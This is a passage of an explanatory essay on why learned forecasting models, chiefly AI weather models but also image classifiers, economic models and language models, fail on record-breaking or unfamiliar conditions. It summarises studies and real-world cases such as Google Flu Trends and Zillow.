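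The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. With two readings a day in every cell, heat records were only about one in 1,100 of the year's temperature readings, so even large errors on them would have little effect on a model's average score. The records are also far from independent, since a heatwave that covers 500 cells for three days can produce 3,000 of them. Because each month has its own limits, some records are mild in absolute terms, such as 18 °C in January in a place where 30 °C is normal in July.

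Zhang and colleagues compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Over all days in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three had smaller wind errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had the smallest errors at nearly all lead times. Its advantage was largest in forecasts a few days ahead or less. Results for 2018 were similar but excluded FuXi, whose forecasts were available only for 2020.

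Lerch and colleagues showed that selecting days by their outcome can favour a model that always forecasts extremes. But HRES forecast about the right number of records, with a slight excess of heat records at short lead times, and its errors over all days were about as large as those of the other models. HRES also did better than the operational version of GraphCast when Zhang and colleagues compared them on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred.

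The choice of reference data is a harder problem. The main test graded the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own analysis, its estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. It used ERA5 to select the record days, and the ECMWF values for those days were slightly less extreme, which may have made them easier for HRES to predict. A second test used the ECMWF analysis both to select the records and to grade HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. HRES did better again, but its forecasts start from that same analysis. A neutral test would use weather station observations, and Messori and colleagues report that the choice of reference data has changed the results of other comparisons.

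The test put HRES at a disadvantage in two other ways. The GraphCast version that produced the 2020 forecasts was trained on data up to 2019, so it may have learned from some weather beyond the 1979–2017 limits. The learned models also started from ERA5, which uses observations from up to nine hours after the starting time, while HRES uses observations from up to three hours after.

### A bias that grows with the record

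The learned models' forecasts were generally too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records. The errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the forecasts near the most extreme value for that location in the training data.

Suppose a city's June record is 38 °C and a model with such a cap predicts only 40% of any excess over that record. It would forecast 38.8 °C for a day that reaches 40 °C, an error of 1.2 degrees, and 40.8 °C for a day that reaches 45 °C, an error of 4.2 degrees.

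HRES had a much smaller bias. Its errors on cold records stayed nearly constant as the record-breaking margin grew, and it mildly underestimated heat and wind records. The published version is slightly less favourable to HRES than the 2025 preprint, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, which described HRES's errors as nearly constant for heat records too.

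Users of a learned model can therefore know in advance that if a record is broken, the true value will probably be more extreme than the forecast. They can't know how large the error will be, because it depends on how far the old record is exceeded, which nobody can measure until the day is over, and there was no upper limit on the error in the tests.

Each model produces a single number without an error bar, so its forecasts don't show when they are likely to be wrong. All of the models forecast fewer records than occurred. Checking one learned model against another would help less than it seems, because they tended to miss the same records. The bias is largest on the days that break records by the widest margin, when hospitals and electricity utilities most need a warning.

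### Can users correct the bias in advance?

An engineer can't correct a model that underpredicts the hottest days just by adding the missing degrees to its forecasts. Suppose the days that reached 40 °C had an average forecast of 38.8 °C, which was 1.2 degrees too low. Many other days with a forecast of 38.8 °C may not have reached 40 °C. If one in ten did and the other nine reached 38.5 °C, the average outcome was 38.65 °C, so the best correction on average would be to lower the forecast by 0.15 degrees.

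Zhang and colleagues in effect tested the simplest correction, which is to shift all of a model's forecasts up or down by the same multiple of their usual spread for that place and month. They then measured recall, the share of actual records that the model forecast, and precision, the share of forecast records that occurred. Shifting heat forecasts upwards catches more records but also causes more false alarms. At every level of recall, HRES had higher precision than GraphCast. A uniform shift therefore can't make GraphCast as good as HRES at distinguishing record-breaking events from others.

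A correction that uses more information might do better. Messori and colleagues describe a method called probabilistic bias correction, which improved most forecasts made several weeks ahead, including forecasts of extremes. It worked on both ECMWF's physics-based model and its learned model, AIFS. But such methods learn from past errors, and a record has no precedent at that place, so a correction for a day that breaks the old record by 7 degrees would also have to extrapolate.

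### Why squared error produces too little spread

Developers train many AI weather models to minimise mean squared error, which can make forecasts too moderate even when the weather is familiar. Suppose a cold front is equally likely to arrive before or after noon, and the afternoon temperature will be 28 °C if it comes early and 40 °C if it comes late. Forecasting 40 °C gives an expected squared error of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 144 = 72. Forecasting 34 °C gives 36, the lowest possible, although the temperature will not be 34 °C.

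Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026), in *Expectations vs. Realities*, prove a general version of this for time series. If X is the information available when the forecast is made and Y is the outcome, then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)]

The forecast with the lowest mean squared error is E[Y|X], the average outcome Y given the available information X. The variance of the outcomes equals the variance of this forecast plus the average variance that remains once X is known. Unless that remaining variance is zero, the best forecasts vary less than the outcomes do, and no model that issues single numbers can both minimise squared error and match the real distribution of outcomes, however large it is or however much data it has.

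For example, suppose daily temperatures follow a bell curve around the seasonal average with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, or a variance of 25. If the information available five days ahead explains 16 of that 25, the best forecasts have a standard deviation of 4 degrees and a mean squared error of 9. Days more than 12.5 degrees above average occur about once in 160 days, but a model making these forecasts predicts them only about once in 1,100 days, a seventh as often, even though its training data contained plenty of them.

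Multiplying each forecast's distance from the average by 1.25 would restore the standard deviation to 5 and produce the right number of very hot days, but it would raise the mean squared error from 9 to 10, or 11%. Closing half the gap, with a standard deviation of 4.5, would raise it by only 3%. Green and colleagues found similar trade-offs on nine real datasets, where accepting up to 5% more squared error often brought the distribution of forecasts much closer to that of outcomes, with a median improvement of 17.3%. However, stretching the forecasts adds no information about which days will be hot.

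The soft cap that Zhang and colleagues observed may occur because the models can't extrapolate, or because they average over uncertain outcomes, which their training rewards. Averaging should matter most at long lead times, when more is uncertain, but the learned models were furthest behind HRES at short ones. This suggests a failure to extrapolate, but it isn't conclusive because HRES's own forecasts also get worse with lead time. A better test would keep the training objective the same and change only the events in the training data.

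### Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, a learned weather model from NVIDIA, and then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. These storms stood in for grey swans, which are extreme events that are physically possible but absent from the historical record.

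They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, Category 3 begins at roughly 988 hectopascals (hPa) and Category 5 at roughly 970. They trained five networks from different random starting weights on each version of the data:

| Data removed before training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| None | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
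| A random quarter, without removing any strong cyclones | About the same |
| All samples with a Category 3–5 cyclone, also about a quarter | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Samples with such cyclones in one ocean basin only (Western Pacific or North Atlantic) | In that basin, all tested storms intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |

The networks in the first and third rows had the same design and training objective, so the objective can't explain the difference. The random removal also rules out the smaller amount of data. But even the networks trained on all the data predicted storms that were too weak, so averaging, or the rarity of strong storms in the data, may explain part of the bias in ordinary weather models.

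In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Nearly all 255 forecasts from the networks trained on all the data reached Category 5, though about a day late. The forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms all showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for the whole five days. Such networks also forecast weakening when they were started from a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data. These forecasts moved back towards the edge of the training range, whereas predictions for Kang and colleagues' images moved all the way to an average answer.

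These forecasts described a plausible moderate storm, and Sun and colleagues stress that nothing in the model's output indicated an error. The networks trained without strong storms also performed about as well as the others on global weather and on Category 1 and 2 cyclones, so a standard evaluation would not have revealed the problem.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic physical balance in cyclones, between the pressure gradient and the forces on the rotating wind. The forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the training data included strong storms. The networks trained on all the data still forecast Category 5 storms fairly well, so the missing balance can't by itself explain why the networks trained without strong storms failed.

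The experiment covers one model and one type of event. Sun and colleagues expect the result to apply to other learned models because those models learn in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues' findings for heat, cold and wind are consistent with that expectation.

### Where the storm goes and how strong it gets

Even without strong storms in their training data, the FourCastNet networks forecast the cyclones' paths about as well as the others did. A cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which aren't unusual when the storm itself is. Other record-breaking events follow a similar pattern:

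- In December 2022, a cold front in the United States lowered temperatures by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Messori and colleagues report that learned models predicted its timing and position better than physics-based ones three to four days ahead, but not its extreme temperature gradient.
- In July 2021, rain in the Chinese province of Henan broke the national hourly record. GraphCast located the rain better than HRES but forecast too little of it.
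- In the summer of 2025, Hong Kong had four rainstorms of the highest warning level in eight days, a record. Learned models captured two of them well, including a week ahead, according to Chan and Kwok (2025), in *A historical record of four black rainstorm episodes in Hong Kong, China*.

AI models can also mispredict a cyclone's path when the path itself is unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall between 2020 and 2024, but did worse than them on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Users therefore can't assume that an AI model's errors will be limited to a storm's strength.

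The evidence from the heatwave that brought 46 °C to Portland is mixed. Messori and colleagues cite a study in which GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were about as accurate as HRES locally, but less accurate over the whole region and period. Both did better than HRES on the sharp drop in temperature that followed.

### Learning from other regions

The networks trained without strong tropical cyclones from one basin did much better than those trained without any, so they must have learned something useful from cyclones elsewhere. For three of the 13 Western Pacific cyclones tested, the networks trained without strong cyclones from that basin did about as well as those trained on all the data. But the examples had to involve similar physics. The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms from outside the tropics with equally low pressure, and these didn't help. They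 get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, not from heat released by condensing water.

In April 2024, one place in the United Arab Emirates received 259.5 mm of rain in 24 hours, reportedly a national record, and Dubai Airport received a year and a half's worth, according to *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier). *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines how learned models handled the event. According to a summary by Messori and colleagues, GraphCast and AIFS forecast the rain up to eight days ahead, though it was about twice the regional maximum in their training data. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models learning from similar events in other regions, which they call translocation.

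The University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth probably based its October 2026 press page, *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, on this paper. The Dubai result doesn't fully support that title, because the rain was unprecedented in the region but not in the global training data. The cyclone experiment suggests that models fail when the training data contains no similar event from any region.

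Translocation is also less reliable than the Dubai case might suggest. Zhang and colleagues defined records locally, so many of their heat records must have been ordinary temperatures somewhere else, yet the learned models underestimated them. A hot day may depend more on local conditions, such as soil and terrain, than a rainstorm does, but these studies don't test that explanation.

If examples from other regions help, simulated ones might too. GlobeNewswire's April 2026 press release, *Can AI Accurately Predict Weather?*, reports that "as few as five cases" of modelled extremes can substantially improve a learned model's forecasts of grey swans. According to the release, a *SIAM News* article by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues summarises the team's findings. The release also describes a feedback loop between learned and physics-based models. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize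 extreme weather* (2025), which pairs a learned emulator with a climate model, may be part of the same work. Until the figure of five can be matched to a published experiment, it remains the team's own claim. The cyclone results make some benefit plausible, but its size would depend on how closely the five cases resemble the storm being forecast.

Training on simulated events also requires a way to produce them. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) start from a real storm and search for small changes to its initial conditions that make it more extreme. They changed Hurricane Fiona (2022), which moved north over the Atlantic, into a storm that turned west like Hurricane Sandy (2012) and had a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They found similar results for four other hurricanes. Such storms are only as realistic as the model that generates them, and a network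 trained on them will also learn that model's errors.

### Do probabilistic models do better?

Zhang and colleagues tested only models that issue a single forecast. Newer learned models produce many possible forecasts, and most developers train them with objectives that reward a realistic distribution, such as the CRPS. This should reduce the averaging that squared error encourages. But these models learn from the same historical data, and Zhang and colleagues expect them to have similar trouble with record-breaking events.

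Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared three AI weather models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones. FGN, a Google DeepMind model, gave the observed positions a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored. GenCast, also from DeepMind, did so for 78%. But both models underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. The spread of the AI models' forecasts was also miscalibrated.

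The forecast winds may be too weak because of bias in the training data, rather than a failure to extrapolate. ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, and the wind speeds forecast by FGN and GenCast resembled ERA5's even after further training on ECMWF's higher-resolution analysis. A model that reproduces this bias will underestimate winds even in storms like those it was trained on. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that the similarity to ERA5 doesn't prove that its bias caused the weak winds. They also chose cyclones that reached hurricane strength, not ones that broke records, so their results can't show how probabilistic models perform on unprecedented storms.

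Developers have reported more favourable results. In their own tests, GraphCast identified extreme heat and cold better than HRES, and GenCast gave better probabilities than ECMWF's ensemble for extreme heat, cold and wind. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), written partly by GraphCast developers and published before Zhang and colleagues' work, concluded from case studies that learned models can produce "skillful extreme weather forecasts for events outside of their training dataset". However, an event can be outside the training dataset because it happened later, without being more extreme than anything in it. The developers' results mostly concern extremes with precedents, so they are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' findings. Messori and colleagues note that independent tests of probabilistic learned models are largely lacking, and that existing studies don't examine records systematically.

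### Combining physics with learning

One hybrid approach uses a learned model to predict the large-scale weather and a physics-based model to fill in the details. Messori and colleagues describe a test on the July 2023 floods in northern China, in which a regional physics-based model took the conditions at its borders from Pangu-Weather, a learned model. It gave useful forecasts, up to 8.5 days ahead, of where more than 400 mm of rain would fall, compared with three days when the border conditions came from a physics-based global model. This is a single event, but it fits the finding that learned models are often better at predicting location and physics-based ones at predicting intensity.

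NeuralGCM, from Google Research, combines a physics-based model with a neural network. It keeps the equations for the motion of the atmosphere but uses the network to replace the approximations for processes such as cloud formation (Thompson, *Dmitrii Kochkov*, 2026). The equations should extrapolate as well as they do in other physics-based models, but the network could still receive inputs unlike any in its training data.

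The most common type of hybrid uses a learned model to correct the output of a physics-based one. In the studies Messori and colleagues reviewed, these corrections usually improve forecasts, including those of heavy rain and strong wind. But they could worsen a good forecast of record-breaking weather. For example, if HRES correctly forecasts 45 °C, a tree-based correction trained only on days up to 38 °C would lower the forecast to about 38 °C if it predicts the temperature directly. If it instead predicts HRES's error and adds that to the forecast, the result would stay much closer to 45 °C.

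## Does accuracy on familiar data carry over to unfamiliar data?

Learned weather models beat HRES on ordinary days but lost to it on record-breaking ones. If rankings usually reversed like this, a utility could learn little about unfamiliar days by comparing models on familiar ones. In tests of image classifiers, however, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that the models that scored best on familiar images also scored best on many kinds of unfamiliar ones.

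### Thousands of models on a line

The researchers trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression to large neural networks, and plotted each one as a point. The horizontal axis was accuracy on held-out images from the training collection, and the vertical axis was accuracy on images from a different source. They stretched both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On these axes, the points fell close to a straight line for many pairs of datasets:

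| Training images | Unfamiliar test images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new collection made in nearly the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A new collection made in nearly the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places (networks pretrained on ImageNet) | 66 | 0.881 |
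| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places (models without pretraining) | 63 | 0.536 |

Accuracy fell on the new images, but models that were equally accurate on the familiar images lost about the same amount. Training a model for longer, or on more images from the same collection, changed its accuracy on both sets but not the relationship between the two. Pretraining on other images changed that relationship for the wildlife cameras but not for the satellite images, perhaps because ImageNet's varied camera angles help only when the angle changes.

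Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simplified model. Two categories of input follow bell curves around opposite centres. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the noise by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier with many inputs,

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, an accuracy of 90% falls to 82%, 95% falls to 88% and 99% falls to 95%, so the classifiers' ranking stays the same. The random movement has little effect because, with many inputs, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the classifier's weights. This argument fails if the direction of the shift is related to what the classifiers learned.

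Even when models' accuracy on unfamiliar data is a perfect linear function of their accuracy on familiar data, the slope depends on the shift, and estimating it requires outcomes from the new conditions. A utility with no heatwave data could expect its better model to stay better, but it wouldn't know how much accuracy either model would lose.

### Where the line breaks

One exception was a task in which models looked for tumours in tissue images, first from several hospitals and then from a new one. Hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph tissue. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation, and training on altered copies of the images only reduced it.

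Miller and colleagues suspected that the images from each hospital were too similar to one another. They reproduced this similarity in CIFAR-10 by replacing a set of photographs with many altered copies of a few of them. The points scattered much more when they did this to the test set than when they did it to the training set. Record days from a single heatwave are also too similar to one another.

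Adding independent noise to every pixel also weakened the relation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images, with an R² of only 0.44. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as real photographs, R² rose to 0.93. Independent noise probably adds a kind of variation that the training images barely contained, so reacting to it had never lowered a model's score on the familiar test.

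Another reason for caution is that the image tests kept the same categories. A foggy photograph of a dog is still correctly labeled "dog", whereas a heatwave moves demand itself outside its previous range.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) had already argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a test score leaves much of a model's behaviour undetermined. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ in other ways. Which of these models it produces depends on arbitrary factors, such as the random starting weights.

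Suppose humidity in the utility's records rises by 2 percentage points with every degree of temperature. One copy of its model adds 50 MW per degree and does not use humidity. Another adds 10 MW per degree and 20 MW per point of humidity. This also comes to 50 MW per degree on every recorded day, so both copies get the same test score. On a 35 °C day with humidity 20 points lower than usual for that temperature, the first copy forecasts 3,600 MW and the second forecasts 3,200 MW.

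D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural failure, in which a model needs a misleading clue to get the best possible score on its training data. They cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks doctors drew around suspicious lesions. Every well-trained copy of such a network should have the same fault. With underspecification, the copies make different predictions on unfamiliar data, and one of them may work well there.

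This difference can reveal underspecification. The researchers trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, checked that their ordinary test scores matched, and then gave them stress tests, each of which checks a specific behaviour the user needs. They tested models in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. In every field, models with matching ordinary scores scored differently on some stress tests. The tumour models show how large such gaps can get, although they differed in design as well as in random seed.

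The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Miller and colleagues' models ranged from poor to excellent, so R² stays close to 1 even with a fair amount of scatter. Most users are choosing between several good models whose test scores differ by a fraction of a point, and the scatter may determine which of these is best on unfamiliar data.

D'Amour and colleagues also suggest that requiring sensible behaviour need not reduce accuracy on familiar data. If both copies of the utility's model miss by 50 MW on ordinary days, the utility can choose the one that handles dry days correctly without losing accuracy on ordinary days. But it can't tell from its records which copy that is, so it needs another way to find out.

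### Economic models and machine learning

Economic theory is one possible source of such information. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models built on a theory of behaviour transfer better to new groups of people than general-purpose machine learning does.

Their data came from experiments in which people valued simple lotteries. A participant might say that a 50% chance of $10, and otherwise nothing, is worth $3 to them. The researchers collected 44 groups of participants from 14 papers, with an average of about 2,750 answers per group. They tested two machine-learning methods, a random forest and kernel regression, which predicts from the answers to similar lotteries. They compared these with two economic models:

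- Expected utility theory has one parameter here, for how quickly extra money loses its value to a person.
- Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) also lets people treat losses differently from gains and misjudge probabilities. The fullest version has four parameters.

When the researchers trained and tested the models within the same group, each machine-learning method beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The margins were modest on average, with CPT's error 1.06 times the random forest's and expected utility's 1.21 times.

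They then fitted each model to one group and tested it on another, for all 44 × 43 = 1,892 ordered pairs. From these errors they built a forecast interval for the error on a group nobody has studied yet. The reasoning extends split conformal prediction from single cases to whole groups:

1. Assume that the new group is exchangeable with the other 44, so that nothing known in advance sets it apart.
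2. The 45 groups then form 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs, and the error the researchers want to predict is equally likely to be the error of any of them.
3. They have observed 1,892 of those pairs, or 95.6%.
4. At least 90% of the observed errors lie between their 5th and 95th percentiles, so that range contains the new error with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.956, or 86%.

| Model | 86% interval for the error on a new group | Error relative to refitting the same model to that group |
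|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | $2.56 to $16.41 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| CPT, four parameters | $2.46 to $15.99 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | $2.71 to $31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | $2.75 to $33.62 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

The lower ends are almost the same, but the upper ends are about twice as high for machine learning. The random forest did better than CPT in about 35% of the pairs, and in many others the two were close. But in its worst pair, the random forest's error was almost 33 times CPT's.

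### Why the economic models transferred better

Overfitting, which means learning quirks of one group that do not hold in another, does not seem to be the main reason the machine-learning methods did worse on new groups. Andrews and colleagues tested this explanation with 30 of the groups, each from a different country, who had valued almost exactly the same lotteries. If overfitting were the main cause, the machine-learning methods should have done worse here too, but all the models had practically the same range of errors.

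The researchers then regrouped the same data so that each group contained everyone's answers about one lottery. The models had to predict the value of lotteries they hadn't seen, and the economic models again did much better. Their advantage therefore seems to come from handling new inputs (covariate shift). They had little or no advantage when the inputs stayed the same and only people's answers changed.

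A simplified example from the paper shows why. Suppose the only training data is one person's answer that a 50% chance of $10 is worth $3. In expected utility theory, z dollars have a value of zᵃ to a person, and a ≈ 0.58 fits this answer, because half of 10ᵃ then equals 3ᵃ. The next question is how much the person would value a lottery that pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise. The theory predicts just under $11, close to the person's answer of $11. A decision tree trained on the same data still predicts $3, which is less than the smaller prize.

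Descriptions of the lotteries, without anyone's answers, also predicted much of the difference in performance. The best single warning sign was a training group in which the larger prize never varied. In those cases, the random forest's error was about 5.5 times CPT's on average, compared with 1.4 times in the remaining pairs. Training on three groups instead of one narrowed the random forest's range of errors considerably, but the economic models were still more accurate.

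This is the fourth sense of predictable failure, because the interval describes how large errors tend to be over many cases. Its guarantee doesn't hold when a trend is known in advance, so a utility couldn't apply it directly to summers that keep getting hotter. The interval also leaves out the most extreme errors. An interval extended to include the largest error in any pair has an upper end of about $28,000 for CPT and $42,500 for the random forest, presumably because a few experiments used very large prizes.

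The comparison covers one kind of decision and two fairly simple machine-learning methods. It also depends on the theory being roughly right about how people value unfamiliar lotteries.

### When more capable language models forecast worse

Language models have learned from far more data than a random forest fitted to one experiment, but the more capable ones do not always extrapolate better. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), a paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, found that they extrapolated worse on problems in which a quantity grows faster than linearly and may then suddenly stop growing or collapse.

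ForecastBench-Sim (FBSim), a new benchmark, tests how well language models forecast games of FreeCiv, in which computer players build rival empires. Each model received a long report on the state of a frozen game and predicted later values, such as the size of a treasury or the number of cities. Because the games were new, no model could have read about the outcomes. The models gave each forecast as five quantiles, which were scored with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The researchers tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and measured their capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many standard tests.

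Each test's result is a rank correlation between capability and forecast quality. It is +1 if the more capable model always forecasts better and −1 if it always forecasts worse.

| Series | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| FBSim, longest horizon | −0.42 | −0.72 to −0.02 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
| Simulated linear growth with a crash | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |
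| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, from the end of 2005 | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| Prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
| US measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 | +0.33 to +0.85 |
| US measles, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 | −0.70 to −0.03 |

The reversal within the measles data is the closest parallel to the weather results, since the same models forecast the same epidemics in both rows. The more capable models did better at two weeks, when growth usually continued, but worse at 16 weeks, when many epidemics had passed their peak. FBSim had a similar reversal, from +0.67 at the shortest horizon to −0.42 at the longest.

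In the simulated epidemics, infections rose for the 60 days that the models saw, and an intervention later cut transmission by 30–70%. The comparison series also crashed, but only after growing in a straight line, and more capable models forecast them better. An appendix to the paper reports no relation in this comparison, which doesn't match the +0.61 in the main text. Under either result, crashes alone did not cause the reversal. The researchers did not test fast growth that continues without a crash, where following the trend would presumably have worked.

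A separate experiment varied capability directly by testing two sizes of Llama 3.1 before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For forecasts of the epidemic series 210 days ahead, the smaller model's median CRPS rose from 190 before post-training to 230 after it, and the larger model's rose from 680 to 23,000. On straight-line series without a crash, all four models had medians between 5 and 7.

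### How the score can reverse the ranking

More capable models did better (+0.45) on FBSim's yes-or-no questions, which the researchers graded with the Brier score. The two scores gave conflicting results even when the researchers calculated both from the same quantiles.

Merrill and colleagues trace this to the upper end of the forecasts. More capable models raised their 90% quantile to follow the growth and left their 10% quantile about where it was. An invented example shows how this can improve one score and ruin another. Suppose seven epidemics out of ten reach 100 cases and three reach 1,000. Forecaster A always gives 200 as the 90% quantile, and forecaster B gives 10,000:

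- Seven outcomes fall below A's quantile and all ten below B's. The right number is nine, so B is slightly better calibrated.
- The CRPS is built from penalties on quantiles. For a 90% quantile, the penalty is 0.9 for each case by which the outcome is above it and 0.1 for each case by which the outcome is below it. A's average penalty is 223 and B's is 963.
- If the question is whether there will be more than 500 cases, A might say 5% and B 40%. B then has the better Brier score, 0.22 compared with 0.27.

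B is better at warning of a large epidemic but much worse at estimating how large it could be. A hospital deciding whether to prepare at all might prefer B, but one deciding how many beds to add would not.

For measles 16 weeks ahead, only 21% of outcomes on average fell below the models' 90% quantiles, so most of those quantiles were too low. This fits poorly with Merrill and colleagues' explanation that the raised quantiles worsened scores because they lay far above the outcome in ordinary seasons. The poor scores may instead come from a minority of enormous overestimates. Several models had average penalties above 100,000 cases, and a CRPS measured in raw cases weights such errors heavily. A score based on percentage errors might show a weaker reversal.

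### Knowing about crashes without forecasting them

For most of these series, the prompt contained only numbers, which may not have been enough for the models to identify an epidemic. Naming the country and start date changed the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. Stating that the numbers described a communicable disease weakened the reversal for measles. Naming the country made no difference for hyperinflation, although models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly about these episodes. Claude Opus 4.6's response mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise Brazil's prices, but its forecasts still followed the trend, with medians about seven million times too high.

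The findings have several other limits:

- The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because growth had broken in them, so these cannot show how often the problem occurs. The measles data are better evidence, because they include all 1,339 usable state-level seasons from 1928 to 1962.
- Influenza showed no reversal. Merrill and colleagues attribute this to its less explosive growth.
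- Some correlations depend on a few models. Without the three from Mistral, the measles correlation at 16 weeks shrinks to −0.20, which could easily be chance.
- In most of the time-series tests, the models used as little reasoning as their settings allowed. Allowing three of the strongest to reason at length hardly changed their long-range measles scores.
- The newest model was Claude Opus 4.6, and the trend need not continue in later ones.

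### What decides whether the ranking holds

Whether a model's test accuracy carries over to new data depends on how the new data differ from the old. If a utility expands into a district with the same climate and similar homes, the model with the best test score is a sensible choice for forecasting demand there. On a 45 °C day, unlike any in the training data, a model's assumptions about how demand changes with temperature matter more than a small lead in accuracy on ordinary days.

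Such assumptions help only if they hold in the new conditions. Exponential growth, for example, describes the early weeks of an epidemic well but leaves out recovery and immunity. An epidemiological model with a fixed population cannot forecast more infections than there are people to infect, but the language models had no such limit when given only unlabelled numbers.

The choice of score determines whether anyone notices the failure. Classification accuracy counts every wrong label as one mistake, and a Brier score for a yes-or-no event cannot exceed 1, so neither can reflect an error a million times larger than usual. Counting how often each model wins also ignores the size of errors. By that measure, the random forest and CPT look fairly similar, even though the random forest's errors are about twice as large at the upper end. A utility may lose little if it is short by 50 MW on twenty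 days but have a blackout if it is short by 1,000 MW on one day.

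## What happened when firms and governments relied on models in new conditions?

Most of the tests described so far were run after the event or on artificial data, so nobody lost money when a model failed. In four well-known cases, people were relying on the forecasts at the time. Google estimated flu levels in the United States from internet searches. The property company Zillow bought homes at prices that depended on its own forecasts. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published forecasts of COVID-19 cases, and the Bank of England set interest rates partly using its inflation forecasts.

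| | Google Flu Trends | Zillow's home purchases | COVID-19 case forecasts | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was new | A pandemic outside the flu season (2009); heavy news coverage of flu (2012–13) | A pandemic, a frozen market, then record price growth | New variants and changing behaviour | Supply shortages, then a war that raised energy prices |
| Error | Missed the first wave in 2009; too high in 2012–13, with the peak three weeks late | Resale prices too high in late 2021 | Too low as cases rose, too high as they fell | More than 8 percentage points too low at the peak |
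| Did the stated uncertainty cover the outcome? | Google published single estimates | Zillow published no intervals for resale prices | Less than half the time in three growth phases, for 95% intervals | Almost certainly not at the peak |
| Fallback | CDC reports, one to two weeks later | Stop buying | Last week's count; data on hospital admissions and deaths | Judgement and outside forecasts, which were no better |
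| Cost | Google stopped publishing in 2015 | A $304 million write-down in one quarter | The CDC withdrew the forecasts; harm unmeasured | Late interest-rate rises; harm hard to separate from the shocks |

### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The CDC collects this figure from clinics, but Google's estimate was available one to two weeks earlier. *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance, reports that Google compared 50 million common searches with the CDC's figures, kept the 45 that matched best and combined them in a linear model.

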